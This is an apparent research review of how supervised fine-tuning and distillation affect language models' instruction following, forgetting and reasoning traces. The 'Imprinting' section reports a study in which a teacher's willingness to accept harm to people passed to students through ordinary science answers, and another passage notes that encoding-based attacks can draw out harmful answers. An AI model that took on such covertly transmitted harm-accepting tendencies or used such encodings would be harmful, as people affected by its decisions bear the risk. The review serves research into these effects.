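### Varying the instructions

For the "varied" rows, the researchers changed the instructions from one training example to the next. For each Sokoban example, they drew four random words as names for the moves and explained in the prompt which word meant which move. For General Points they used several sets of card values, such as 8 for every face card, or 7, 8 and 9 for jack, queen and king.

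A student that always writes "Up" now gives the required word a very low probability in almost every example, so its loss is high. Success under new instructions rose to between 64% and 92%, while success on the fake tests fell to zero. The Sokoban students had trained on words but could also use digits and symbols, so they had evidently learned to apply whatever names the prompt gave, not just a longer list. The change lowered Qwen's score on the trained version of Sokoban by seven points, but both students improved on the trained version of General Points.

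Lin and colleagues also tried to preserve the students' original ability to follow instructions by keeping them close to their starting models, in one case by penalising the squared change in the weights. With the strongest such penalty, Llama reached 48%, 62% and 67% on the three renamed versions of Sokoban, but only 77% on the trained version. It did better than plain SFT under new instructions, but worse than training on varied instructions on all four versions. In General Points, even the weakest weight penalty cut Llama's score on the trained version from 71% to 56%, and Llama solved only 17% and 25% of hands under the new card values. Limiting weight changes restricts everything the student can learn, including how to solve the puzzle.

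The other method penalised the KL divergence between the student's and the original model's predictions. In General Points, the two weaker KL penalties left Llama at 0% under the new card values and at 65% or more on the fake test. The strongest cut its score on the trained version to 10%. The method measures the divergence only on the training prompts, so, like the SFT loss, it has no term for prompts with other instructions. The researchers don't discuss this weakness. In Sokoban, the strongest KL penalty helped Llama with some of the new names, but Qwen still scored 88% on the fake test.

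### Harder puzzles and worked reasoning

Varied instructions were not enough to solve the test that Chu and colleagues had used, in which face cards count as 11, 12 and 13. Students trained on bare answers with varied instructions solved only 7% (Qwen) and 6% (Llama) of hands. The test gives new instructions and also requires arithmetic with numbers above 10, which did not occur in training. Lin and colleagues overstate their result for the card game when they write that varied prompts effectively resolve the failures that Chu and colleagues reported, because Lin and colleagues' own scores on this test barely changed.

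Including worked reasoning in the demonstrations improved generalisation even when the instructions stayed fixed. The researchers trained another model, Qwen3-8B, on each task by reinforcement learning, had it write 16 answers with reasoning to every problem, and kept the correct ones for SFT. Both students then solved 86% of hands when face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13. They also solved 80% of hands that contained a number from 14 to 19, compared with 2% for students trained on bare answers.

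Worked reasoning also helped with harder Sokoban puzzles, though less. On the hardest version, with a 10-by-10 grid and two boxes, training on bare answers with fixed instructions gave 19% for Qwen and 8% for Llama, and varying the instructions changed this to 9% and 12%. Training on worked reasoning gave 28% and 24%, and varying the instructions as well raised this to 40% and 30%. Reinforcement learning after a short period of SFT on the same kind of reasoning gave 10% and 2%. Worked reasoning with varied instructions outperformed reinforcement learning on every real test except five-card General Points, where Llama scored 23%, compared with 37% for reinforcement learning.

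A worked solution to a card puzzle shows how to look for a formula, while the answer alone shows only that one formula works for one hand. Worked solutions therefore also widen coverage, because they include the intermediate steps that a harder problem requires.

### What this means for distillation

The clearest evidence for the frozen-prompt effect comes from training on bare answers, which search programs produced in both tasks, so it does not come from distillation. Only the demonstrations with worked reasoning came from a teacher model, and the effect was weaker in those. With fixed instructions, the General Points students still solved at least 90% of hands when face cards counted as 5 or 7, and scored zero on the fake test. But in Sokoban, Llama solved 99% of puzzles under the old names and only 32%, 43% and 21% under the new ones, and scored 32% on the fake test. Qwen did better with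 letters and numbers (73% and 80%) but solved only 22% with mixed symbols. Varied instructions raised all six scores under the new names to at least 95%.

The effect may be weaker because a worked solution often restates a card's value before using it, which gives the student practice in looking the value up. Lin and colleagues did not test this.

The argument about the loss applies no matter who wrote the demonstrations. It also seems to apply when the student matches a teacher's full probabilities, since these reflect only what the teacher would do under the instructions it was given. What the student learns from these probabilities can carry over to unseen inputs, as it did with Ojha and colleagues' coloured digits, so the effect might again be weaker. In on-policy distillation, the instructions still come from the developer's list of prompts. Lin and colleagues tested neither method,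 so the frozen-prompt effect remains a prediction for both.

Distillation with full probabilities provides some evidence that a constant part of the prompt limits where training takes effect. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled a Gemma model into a smaller one on harmless tasks and always tested the student in the usual chat format. Training in that format raised the student's score for following instructions from 22 to 30, but also raised the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 16% to 51%. Training on the same tasks as plain text raised the score only to 24 and the success rate only to 19%.

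Results with teacher-written data also cast doubt on the idea that SFT is inherently bad at generalising. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. The student did worse on these tasks than a model trained by reinforcement learning when SFT used one correct answer per problem from a larger Qwen model. It did about as well when SFT used the same number of answers as reinforcement learning, about 138,000, including wrong ones. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) likewise concludes that generalisation depends jointly on the data, the optimisation and the model's abilities.

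Hou and colleagues report a score that resembles the navigation failure. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the student trained on one teacher answer per problem scored 1.1%, compared with 9.2% before training and 45.7% after reinforcement learning. Guessing among the usual ten options would give about 10%, so the student was probably writing its answers in a form that the scoring software did not recognise. This might happen after training on thousands of mathematics problems with the same answer format.

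### Which kinds of variation help

The random move names worked because the correct answer changed along with the instructions. Paraphrasing an instruction, by contrast, leaves the correct answer unchanged. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) trained models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, always with the same instruction, and then tested them with ten paraphrases of it. Training reduced the variation in scores between paraphrases by 54% to 71% for models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. It made no reliable difference for a model with 8 billion parameters, whose scores varied little to begin with.

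Similar scores across paraphrases of an instruction are compatible with the frozen-prompt effect. A student that ignored the instruction would score the same under every paraphrase, so a test that only uses paraphrases can't detect this. The test has to include instructions that require different answers.

Changing a prompt's format can still reduce performance when the meaning stays the same, even in models trained with reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train small language models on household tasks in a text-based world. Two of the models succeeded more than 90% of the time with the prompt format used in training, but performance dropped when the same information came in a different order or layout. The results may differ from Choi's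 because these changes also moved or relabelled the description of the current situation, which Choi's paraphrases left alone.

In *Only-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) studied how many different instructions a model needs to see in training before it can follow new ones. They trained small models from scratch to apply a stated replacement rule to a string of letters. For example, given the rule "replace *iss* with *art*", the model should turn "mississippi" into "martissippi". Every training set had a million examples, but the number of different rules varied. Models that saw over 1,000 rules learned to apply new ones, while models that saw fewer than 300 never did, despite having more than 3,000 examples of each rule.

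The rules also had to differ enough from one another. Models trained on up to 500 rules with highly repetitive patterns, such as *aaabbbccc*, never generalised to less repetitive ones. A pretrained student may need fewer instructions than Zhang and colleagues' models did, because it only has to keep an ability that they had to learn.

An easier way to vary prompts would be to encode the same text as different tokens. A model normally receives "river" in one standard encoding, perhaps as a single token, but "riv" followed by "er" spells the same word. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, tested whether such re-encodings can replace new prompts. Using the original 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the teacher, they trained a copy to respond to re-encoded prompts as the teacher responded to the standard encoding. They then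 cut the number of distinct prompts to a half, a quarter and an eighth, both with and without extra re-encodings of the remaining prompts to make up the difference.

The extra re-encodings did not make up for the missing prompts, and with few prompts they made the results worse. Training on all the prompts lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 7.5 points. Training on a quarter of them lowered it by 22 points, or 34 with extra re-encodings. With an eighth of the prompts, the extra re-encodings also left the model more vulnerable to attacks that use unusual encodings to obtain harmful answers. Yet in every run the model had learned to treat different encodings of the same new prompt much more alike. A re-encoded prompt has the same meaning and target answer as the original, so it can teach the model that the encoding doesn't matter, but not how answers should change with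 meaning.

This part of the study used one model and one training run per condition. The extra re-encodings also reduced the weight of the standard encoding in the loss, which might have contributed to the drop in accuracy. However, when Wolf and colleagues kept the same loss weights but trained the model to match internal representations instead of output probabilities, its robustness and accuracy hardly depended on the number of prompts. Prompts with different meanings may therefore be needed only when training matches outputs, as standard distillation does.

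## How training on one kind of prompt changes answers to other kinds

Fine-tuning can worsen a model's answers to prompts unrelated to the training task, because the model uses the same parameters for all prompts. For example, a student model trained on everyday chat can become worse at competition mathematics.

### Shared weights

Training can fix a student's errors on the training inputs and make its correct answer on another input wrong, as a small change to the two-weight example shows. The teacher's weights are $(2,1)$ and every training input has the form $(a,0)$, but the student now starts at $(0,3)$. On the input $(1,1)$, which is outside the training set, student and teacher both give 3. Training moves the student's first weight to 2, which fixes its errors on the training inputs but raises its output on $(1,1)$ to 5. The student's original answer matched the teacher's only because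 the errors in its two weights cancelled, and training corrected only the first weight.

More generally, let $f_\theta(x')$ be some output of the student on input $x'$, such as the log-probability of a token, and let $\ell_x(\theta)$ be the loss on a training example $x$. One small step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the output by about

$$\Delta f_\theta(x') \approx -\eta\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')^\top\,\nabla_\theta \ell_x(\theta).$$

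To first order, the output on $x'$ stays the same only if the two gradients are at right angles. In a language model, the same parameters contribute to answers on very different subjects, so the two gradients are likely to overlap somewhat. The change in the output on $x'$ also grows with the learning rate and the size of the training gradient.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes most forgetting under SFT to tokens that contradict a confident model. Suppose the student gives "So" a probability of 98% and "Hence" 1%, but the training text has "Hence". Training must raise the model's internal score for "Hence" by $\log 98 \approx 4.6$ relative to "So" to make the two equally likely. If the student had spread its probability evenly over 100 words, any increase would make "Hence" the most likely. Leaving the contradicting tokens out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting on the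 paper's benchmarks. Text that a model samples from itself contains few such tokens.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that how much a model forgets depends on how far fine-tuning has moved it from the original, measured by KL divergence on the new task. Many different models can solve that task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original, while SFT can end up much further away.

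### A shift in the task or style the model infers

Before a model can answer a prompt well, it has to infer what kind of text the prompt calls for. If $z$ stands for a task or a style of answering, one can write

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z).$$

Fine-tuning might change $p(z \mid x)$, the probability that the model uses style $z$ on prompt $x$, without changing how well it reasons in each style. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems when it reasons in its own style and 50% when it reasons in another model's. If training makes it use the other style 80% of the time, its accuracy falls to $0.2 \times 90 + 0.8 \times 50 = 58\%$, even though it has not become worse at reasoning in either style.

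Kotha and colleagues proposed an account of this kind, called implicit inference, in 2023. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites their work as evidence that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. The two explanations are compatible, since a shift in inference also occurs through changes to shared weights. But they suggest different remedies, because a model has to relearn an ability that training erased, while a small adjustment may bring back one that it has stopped using.

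### Everyday chat and competition mathematics

Off-model SFT means fine-tuning one model (the student) on answers from another (the teacher). In 2026, a team of AI safety researchers studied why it often makes students less capable. Their students were Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, and their teachers ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each student trained on a teacher's answers to Alpaca, a collection of general chat requests. The researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

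Each student then answered 200 questions from each of four tests. Scores mostly held up on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Some students did much worse on two mathematics tests, MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems. The size of the drop depended heavily on which student was paired with which teacher, and scores fell more on harder problems. The damage seemed to be to the students' reasoning, since an MMLU answer is a single token while an olympiad solution may need a long chain of reasoning.

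Weaker teachers do not fully explain why the students got worse, because Qwen students also declined after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both stronger models. The researchers fitted a line relating each student's drop in performance to the gap in ability between teacher and student, and it predicted a substantial drop even with no gap. Llama models accounted for most of the relationship.

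Another explanation was that training on text to which the student assigns low probability changes its weights erratically. However, the probability a student assigned to its teacher's answers was only weakly related to how much ability it lost. The researchers also trained students on lists of three-digit numbers from a teacher. The students assigned these even lower probability than the chat answers, but lost much less ability. This counts against a simple version of the confident-conflict account, although average probability does not distinguish tokens that contradict a student's confident prediction from tokens where its prediction was uncertain.

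Training might also have acted like random noise in the weights. To test this, the team trained students on an even mixture of examples labelled mode A or mode B, where B marked the other model's answers, and then tested them under each label. The mathematics scores fell only under B, whereas noise should have lowered them in both modes. However, the labels gave the students a cue for keeping the two kinds of answer apart, which ordinary training data lacks. When the team trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, both Qwen students still showed the separation, but Llama-3.3-70B seemed to get worse in both modes.

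The researchers favoured another explanation, that the student adopts a style of reasoning it is bad at using. For example, Qwen models normally lay out mathematics with headings and typeset formulas, but they stopped doing so after training on Llama's chat answers. If this explanation is right, restoring the old style should restore the old scores. To test this, the team gave students trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers a little more training, using general chat answers that the same students had written before any of this training. Their mathematics scores usually recovered quickly, although the extra data was not about mathematics.

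Damaged students also did better when their solutions began with text the same model had written before this training. That text raised the scores of Qwen students trained on Llama's answers much faster than those of Llama models, so the benefit did not come only from revealing part of the solution. Two Qwen3 models with a separate reasoning mode lost less performance when they trained on answers alone and reasoned only during the tests. Students trained on their own answers, written in the voice of a pirate, lost little or no performance despite the big change of style, except on IFEval, which penalises some features of pirate talk.

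Alpaca contains some simple mathematics problems, and short, poor solutions to these might have taught the students bad habits. But the researchers got the same result when they removed these problems and trained the students again. This result also fits the explanation based on style. The chat data shows the student its teacher's style, but hardly ever how the teacher works through a long proof, so the student learns the style without the examples it would need to reason well in it.

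In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) varied only which model wrote the final wording of the training answers. GPT-4.1 answered a set of prompts, and then either GPT-4.1 or the student itself, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrote the answers. Students trained on their own rewrites kept more of their accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, than students trained on GPT-4.1's rewrites. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered GPQA scores, while rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B preserved them about as well as the student's own. Accuracy seems to have depended on how close the text was to the student's usual output, rather than on how capable its author was. However, the student's own rewrites taught the intended behaviour less strongly.

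Training a model on answers in its own wording does not always prevent forgetting. In *Surgical Post-Training* (2026), training Qwen3-8B on correct answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered its score even on the kind of reasoning it was practising, from 46.8% to 41.0%. Training it on its own correct answers also caused notable forgetting and hardly improved its reasoning.

### Whether abilities are erased or unused

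The quick recovery in the off-model experiments suggests that much of the lost ability was still there, because a few general chat answers can't teach a model olympiad mathematics. But the recovery was not always complete. When the researchers let a damaged Qwen student try each olympiad problem up to 64 times, its pass@k moved closer to the original model's but stayed below it. Reinforcement learning on olympiad problems restored some students but not others. After training that updated all its weights, Llama-3.3-70B did not fully recover even when retrained on its own earlier answers.

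*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) argues that fine-tuning often leaves a model's knowledge intact and damages only its "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a given task. Keeping the model's lowest layers fixed during a series of fine-tuning tasks raised final accuracy from 11% to 44%, while the other techniques reached at most 22%. As *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* notes, brief training on a few old examples can undo such losses, so a single test score doesn't show whether the model has lost the knowledge or just isn't applying it.

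*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* compared internal features before and after SFT on reasoning. It found evidence that training had repurposed some shared features and suppressed others that were specific to the base model. Suppressed features may be easy to revive, but repurposed ones may be harder to restore without losing what the student has just learned.

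### Training on mathematics alone

Chat training harmed performance on mathematics, and the reverse can also happen. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote solutions with or without long reasoning, and they kept those with correct final answers. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same problems with GRPO, rewarding correct answers. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

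| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT, long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| SFT, no long reasoning | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.)

After SFT on long reasoning, nearly all of the apparent gain on other kinds of reasoning came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 68.6. On the other three tests, the average rose only from 36.6 to 37.5, and the coding score fell from 29.7 to 21.9. With reinforcement learning, the average on those three tests rose to 46.2.

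Among the non-reasoning tasks, the IFEval score fell from 69.2 to 42.3 after SFT on long reasoning. The score on HaluEval, where a model judges whether a text contains made-up information, fell from 35.7 to 2.3. Like the MMLU-Pro score in Hou and colleagues' study, 2.3 is far below the score expected from guessing, so some of the loss in the last column may come from wrongly formatted answers rather than lost knowledge.

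Huan and colleagues also counted the tokens in each trained model's output that the original model would have ranked lower. In a resignation email to a boss, the model trained by reinforcement learning produced 14 such tokens and the SFT model produced 158. The SFT model's tokens included many instances of "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", which it had learned to use in mathematics to second-guess itself.

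The KL divergence from the original model followed the same pattern. For SFT without long reasoning, it was 0.372 on mathematics prompts and 0.283 on IFEval prompts. For reinforcement learning, it was 0.084 and 0.019, respectively. The gap between the two methods was proportionally larger on the IFEval prompts, which were unlike those in training. A later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* identifies on-policy training as the key to transfer, whether the signal comes from rewards or from supervised learning.

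Other researchers have questioned whether off-policy training is to blame for forgetting. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that SFT lowered general capability scores by 33.2 points on average. But Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, show that such losses depend heavily on the training settings. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools and compared two SFT runs. The run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but 9.27 points higher on a range of earlier abilities. In another setting, where an earlier paper had reported severe forgetting, they found an SFT configuration that matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere.

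A developer who tunes only for the new task would choose the more destructive run to gain that one point. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, likewise found that a smaller learning rate substantially reduces the damage. Joshi and colleagues did not repeat Huan and colleagues' mathematics experiment, so it is unclear how much of that result would remain after careful tuning. On-policy training may still be the safer choice for a developer who can't test many settings, because on-policy self-distillation was less sensitive to them. But self-distillation could also cause severe forgetting when Joshi and colleagues chose settings based only on the new task.

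### Losing explicit reasoning

Fine-tuning can also stop a model from writing out its reasoning. Many models write a reasoning trace between special markers before they answer, but ordinary training data contains only answers. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) fine-tuned four models that write such traces, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on chemistry questions whose answers included explanations but no separate trace. It counted a trace as valid if it was complete, was not empty and could be separated from the answer.

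For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the share of chemistry answers with a valid trace fell to zero, even though accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. The loss of valid traces also spread to school mathematics, which was not in the training data. With its default format, Qwen3-8B produced a valid trace for only 60% of the GSM8K problems. Its accuracy was 98% on those and 80% overall, which implies about 53% on the rest. The model could still reason well when it produced a valid trace, although those problems may also have been easier.

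The results depended on how the training data represented the missing trace. Llama-R1-8B kept valid traces for 71% of chemistry questions when the data contained an empty pair of markers, but for none when the data left the markers out. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, leaving the markers out was safer. Each model did better with the format that was not its default.

When training examples contain empty reasoning traces, the loss trains the student not to reason. Twist and colleagues therefore kept the empty markers in the text but left them out of the loss. This preserved many more traces in Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, and raised Llama-R1-8B's share of valid traces in chemistry from zero to 62%. Training Llama-R1-8B on traces written by GPT-5-mini worked even better, producing nearly 100% valid traces on all three tests. But the same method left Olmo-3-7B with valid traces on only 22% of GSM8K problems,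 mostly because it started traces without finishing them. A student can also keep its traces but lose subtler features of them, such as expressions of doubt.

### More data for one task

Training on more examples of a narrow task can do more harm to a model's answers on other tasks. Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, distilled Qwen3-32B into smaller students that sort financial headlines into 35 categories. They made the main student by removing half of the teacher's parameters, and this step alone lowered the MMLU score from 83.6 to 40.3. They varied the number of headlines and the form of the teacher's answers.

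When the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the category label alone, it lost more general knowledge as the number of headlines grew. When it also learned to match the teacher's written reasoning about each headline, with half the loss weight on the reasoning, it regained some of the knowledge it had lost in pruning. A label is only a few tokens long, so each of 100,000 headlines trains the student in only a few states, all at the point of naming a category. A reasoning trace covers hundreds of states or more, in ordinary prose. Headlines about mergers and earnings are very unlikely to have taught the student the law or biology that MMLU also tests, so some of that knowledge had probably survived the pruning in a form the student could not use.

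The form of training also mattered. Students that learned only labels through LoRA stayed close to the pruned model's general scores. Ghita and colleagues also trained the full, unpruned teacher on 200,000 of its own answers. Its MMLU score stayed at about 82, but its score on MMLU-Pro, which requires more reasoning, fell from 65.5 to between 57 and 59. A loss of about seven points on the harder test is not negligible, though the researchers say this training did no material damage to general knowledge. Most of the damage in the small students still came from pruning, so fine-tuning an intact model should cause milder losses.

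### Copying the teacher's wording

Student models can also pick up a teacher's phrasing faster than its judgement. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five open models on 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat, which provides text but not probabilities. GPT-4o scored the results. The table gives Qwen2.5-14B's scores on new prompts from the training collection and on three other sets of prompts.

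| Training | Same collection | Dolly | SelfInst | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 49.1 | 49.4 | 50.0 |
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 50.6 | 48.2 | 49.4 | 49.7 |
| Adversarial on-policy training | 52.1 | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.6 |

In the adversarial method, a second model learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and the student learns by reinforcement to produce answers that the second model mistakes for the teacher's. The SFT student shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the adversarially trained student did, yet its answers scored lower. A student can increase its word overlap by copying stock phrases, which are easy to learn and appear everywhere. SFT did sometimes raise scores on other kinds of prompts. Llama-3.2-3B, which was the weakest student on the training collection before training, improved on all three other sets. The differences are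 also small, and the researchers chose each saved model partly by its GPT-4o score.

### Imprinting

The phrasing of a teacher's answers can pass on more than style. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether training a student on correct answers to ordinary science questions can change its decisions in situations the questions don't mention. They used 22 short scenarios with opposite endings to make two teachers from Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people and one less willing. They measured the difference with ManagerBench, in which a model runs an operation and must choose between its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. The original model avoided the harmful option in 50.6% of scenarios, the harm-accepting teacher in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3%. The teachers scored almost the same on knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

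All the teachers then answered questions from a pool of 16,364 in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every teacher had answered correctly, so the training sets had the same questions and only correct answers. None of the sets contained harmful requests or refusals. The students, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and Granite-4.1-8B, came from other model families.

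The table shows how often two of the students avoided the harmful option, in percent. It includes an on-policy version that used 6,943 questions.

| Student and method | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SFT | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Granite, SFT | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |
| Qwen, on-policy | 28.4 | 35.5 | 35.8 |
| Granite, on-policy | 33.4 | 39.5 | 42.5 |

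With SFT, results differed between the two altered teachers by 28 points for Qwen and 23 for Granite. The ordering was the same for Ministral. The on-policy differences were smaller, at 7 and 9 points, but they show that a student can pick up the tendency from a teacher's scores without any of the teacher's text. The number of questions also differed, so the comparison does not establish that on-policy training is safer.

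The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen made the teachers from a Mistral model, and there was little difference between teachers when they used Granite. On two tests of whether a model complies with harmful requests, the students' results did not consistently follow their teachers'. The altered teachers had not differed significantly from the originals on those tests either.

To find which parts of the text passed on the tendency, Tang and Yen looked for positions where the teacher that wrote the answer and the opposite teacher would have chosen different next tokens. These positions made up about 2% of the text and often fell on ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving them out of the loss cut the difference between the students from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen, and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions reduced it little or not at all. Accuracy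 on new science questions did not change significantly.

Paraphrasing the training answers did not remove the effect, although its size varied widely. The difference was 26.5 points when Granite rewrote the answers and Qwen trained on them, but 3.7 points when Ministral did both. The rewriter could also introduce its own tendencies. Training on Granite's rewrites of the original teacher's answers raised Qwen's harm avoidance by 18.6 points over the untrained student.

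Shared weights explain why training a student on science can change its unrelated decisions, but not why those decisions move towards the teacher's. Ojha and colleagues found with images that matching a teacher's exact choices constrains a student more tightly than matching its final answers. Those choices evidently reflect more about the teacher than its knowledge of science, so spillover can pass on the teacher's traits as well as damage the student's own. In image models, it can even pass on robustness.

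Attempts to correct the students afterwards also had side effects. In the Qwen student of the original teacher, supervised fine-tuning on safety data lowered harm avoidance from 45.6% to 3.1% and accuracy on new science questions from 54.8% to 41.6%. Preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, raised harm avoidance to 52.1% in that student but only to 39.3% in the student of the harm-accepting teacher.

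### Mixing in the student's own answers

A lower learning rate is the easiest protection against forgetting, but it may not be enough when the teacher writes very differently from the student. Qwen3-32B lost GPQA accuracy after training on answers by Claude Opus. De la Fuente and Conmy recovered most of that accuracy by mixing in Qwen3-32B's own answers to general instructions unrelated to the behaviour they wanted to teach, and the student still learned the behaviour.

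When Claude Sonnet answered the same extra instructions, GPQA accuracy did not recover, so more varied prompts were not enough. The answers had to come from the student. Adding the student's own answers after the main training also restored its accuracy, but it weakened the behaviour the student had just learned. The quick repair in the off-model experiments may likewise weaken what the student learned from the teacher.

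### Soft labels from the student itself

Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, keep the reference answers but change the targets. In their method, gold-conditioned distillation, the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student whose prompt also contains the complete reference answer $y$ and a request to repeat it. If $\phi(x,y)$ is that longer prompt, the loss is

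$$L_{\text{GCD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid \phi(x,y), y_{<t})\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

Plain SFT pushes the probability of every token except the reference token towards zero. In gold-conditioned distillation, the teacher is given the reference answer. It also favours the reference token, but leaves some probability on alternatives that the model was already likely to produce, such as "mass" where the reference has "weight". Zhu and colleagues examined positions where the teacher gave the reference token a lower probability. At these positions, the original model gave 88% of its probability to its five most likely tokens. Those same tokens had 5% of the probability after SFT and 10% after gold-conditioned distillation.

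The effect on forgetting was correspondingly small. After training on tool use, four models scored 1.0 to 8.2 points higher on that task than with SFT. Their averages on five general tests were at most 0.8 points higher than with SFT, and still 1.2 to 4.7 points below those of the original models.

An on-policy version preserved more of the model's general ability but could fail to teach it new facts. On questions about news from after its original training, Llama-3.1-8B reached 48% accuracy with SFT and 46% with gold-conditioned distillation, but only 6% with the on-policy version. Its average on the general tests fell from 66.0 to 60.5 with SFT, 61.9 with gold-conditioned distillation and 65.1 with the on-policy version. On-policy training adds few new facts because the teacher corrects what the student writes, and a student that knows nothing about an event can't write much about it.

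Zhu and colleagues used the same learning rate for all three methods on each model. Given Joshi and colleagues' results, a lower rate might have preserved more of the models' general abilities than changing the targets did.

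## Self-distillation from a teacher that has seen the solution

A teacher with a reference answer in its prompt can also score text that the student wrote. Developers use this form of self-distillation when they have correct solutions but no stronger model to learn from. The student attempts a problem unaided, and the teacher copy scores the attempt with some extra context $c$, such as a correct solution, in its prompt. The loss is the on-policy one with $c$ added for the teacher:

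$$L_{\text{SD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\; y\sim p_S(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) call their version self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. In one example, Qwen3-8B writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback is to leave out $n$. With that feedback in its prompt, the same model gives a lower probability to the few tokens that include $n$ and leaves most others unchanged. SDPO doesn't need outside solutions, because the added context can be an error message or a correct answer from another attempt by the student.

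On four sciences and a tool-use task, SDPO beat the better of two GRPO versions in seven of ten comparisons after five hours of training. The largest gains were in chemistry, where Qwen3-8B reached 80.9% with SDPO and 74.5% with GRPO, and Olmo3-7B-Instruct reached 80.0% with SDPO and 57.5% with GRPO. On average, SDPO's answers were less than a third as long as GRPO's.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied SDPO to competition mathematics. The answers became shorter here too, but the scores fell. They attribute the drop in scores to a loss of epistemic verbalization, their term for a model writing out its doubts with words such as "Wait" and "Hmm".

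### How much the context reveals

Kim and colleagues describe contexts by their conditional mutual information with the correct response. This is the average amount by which a context reduces uncertainty about that response, for someone who already has the problem. If $y^*$ is the correct response and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, then

$$I(y^*; c \mid x) = H(y^* \mid x) - H(y^* \mid x, c).$$

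If a problem has four equally likely answers, the uncertainty is 2 bits. A hint that rules out two answers removes 1 bit, and a full solution removes both bits.

To see how context changes a model's writing, the researchers took 100 problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes long reasoning traces, had solved in one to four of eight attempts. The model answered them with no context and with each of three kinds of help: a complete correct response, including its reasoning trace; only the final write-up from that response, about 640 tokens; and a new response the model had written with the complete one in its prompt. The table gives counts of ten uncertainty words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

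| Context | Share correct | Tokens per answer | Uncertainty words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Final write-up only | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Response written with the solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The count fell from 182.5 to 8.8 partly because the answers were shorter, but it still fell by about two thirds per thousand tokens, from about 14 to 5. The final write-up more than doubled accuracy but hardly changed the style, so the doubt disappeared mostly because of the detailed reasoning in the prompt.

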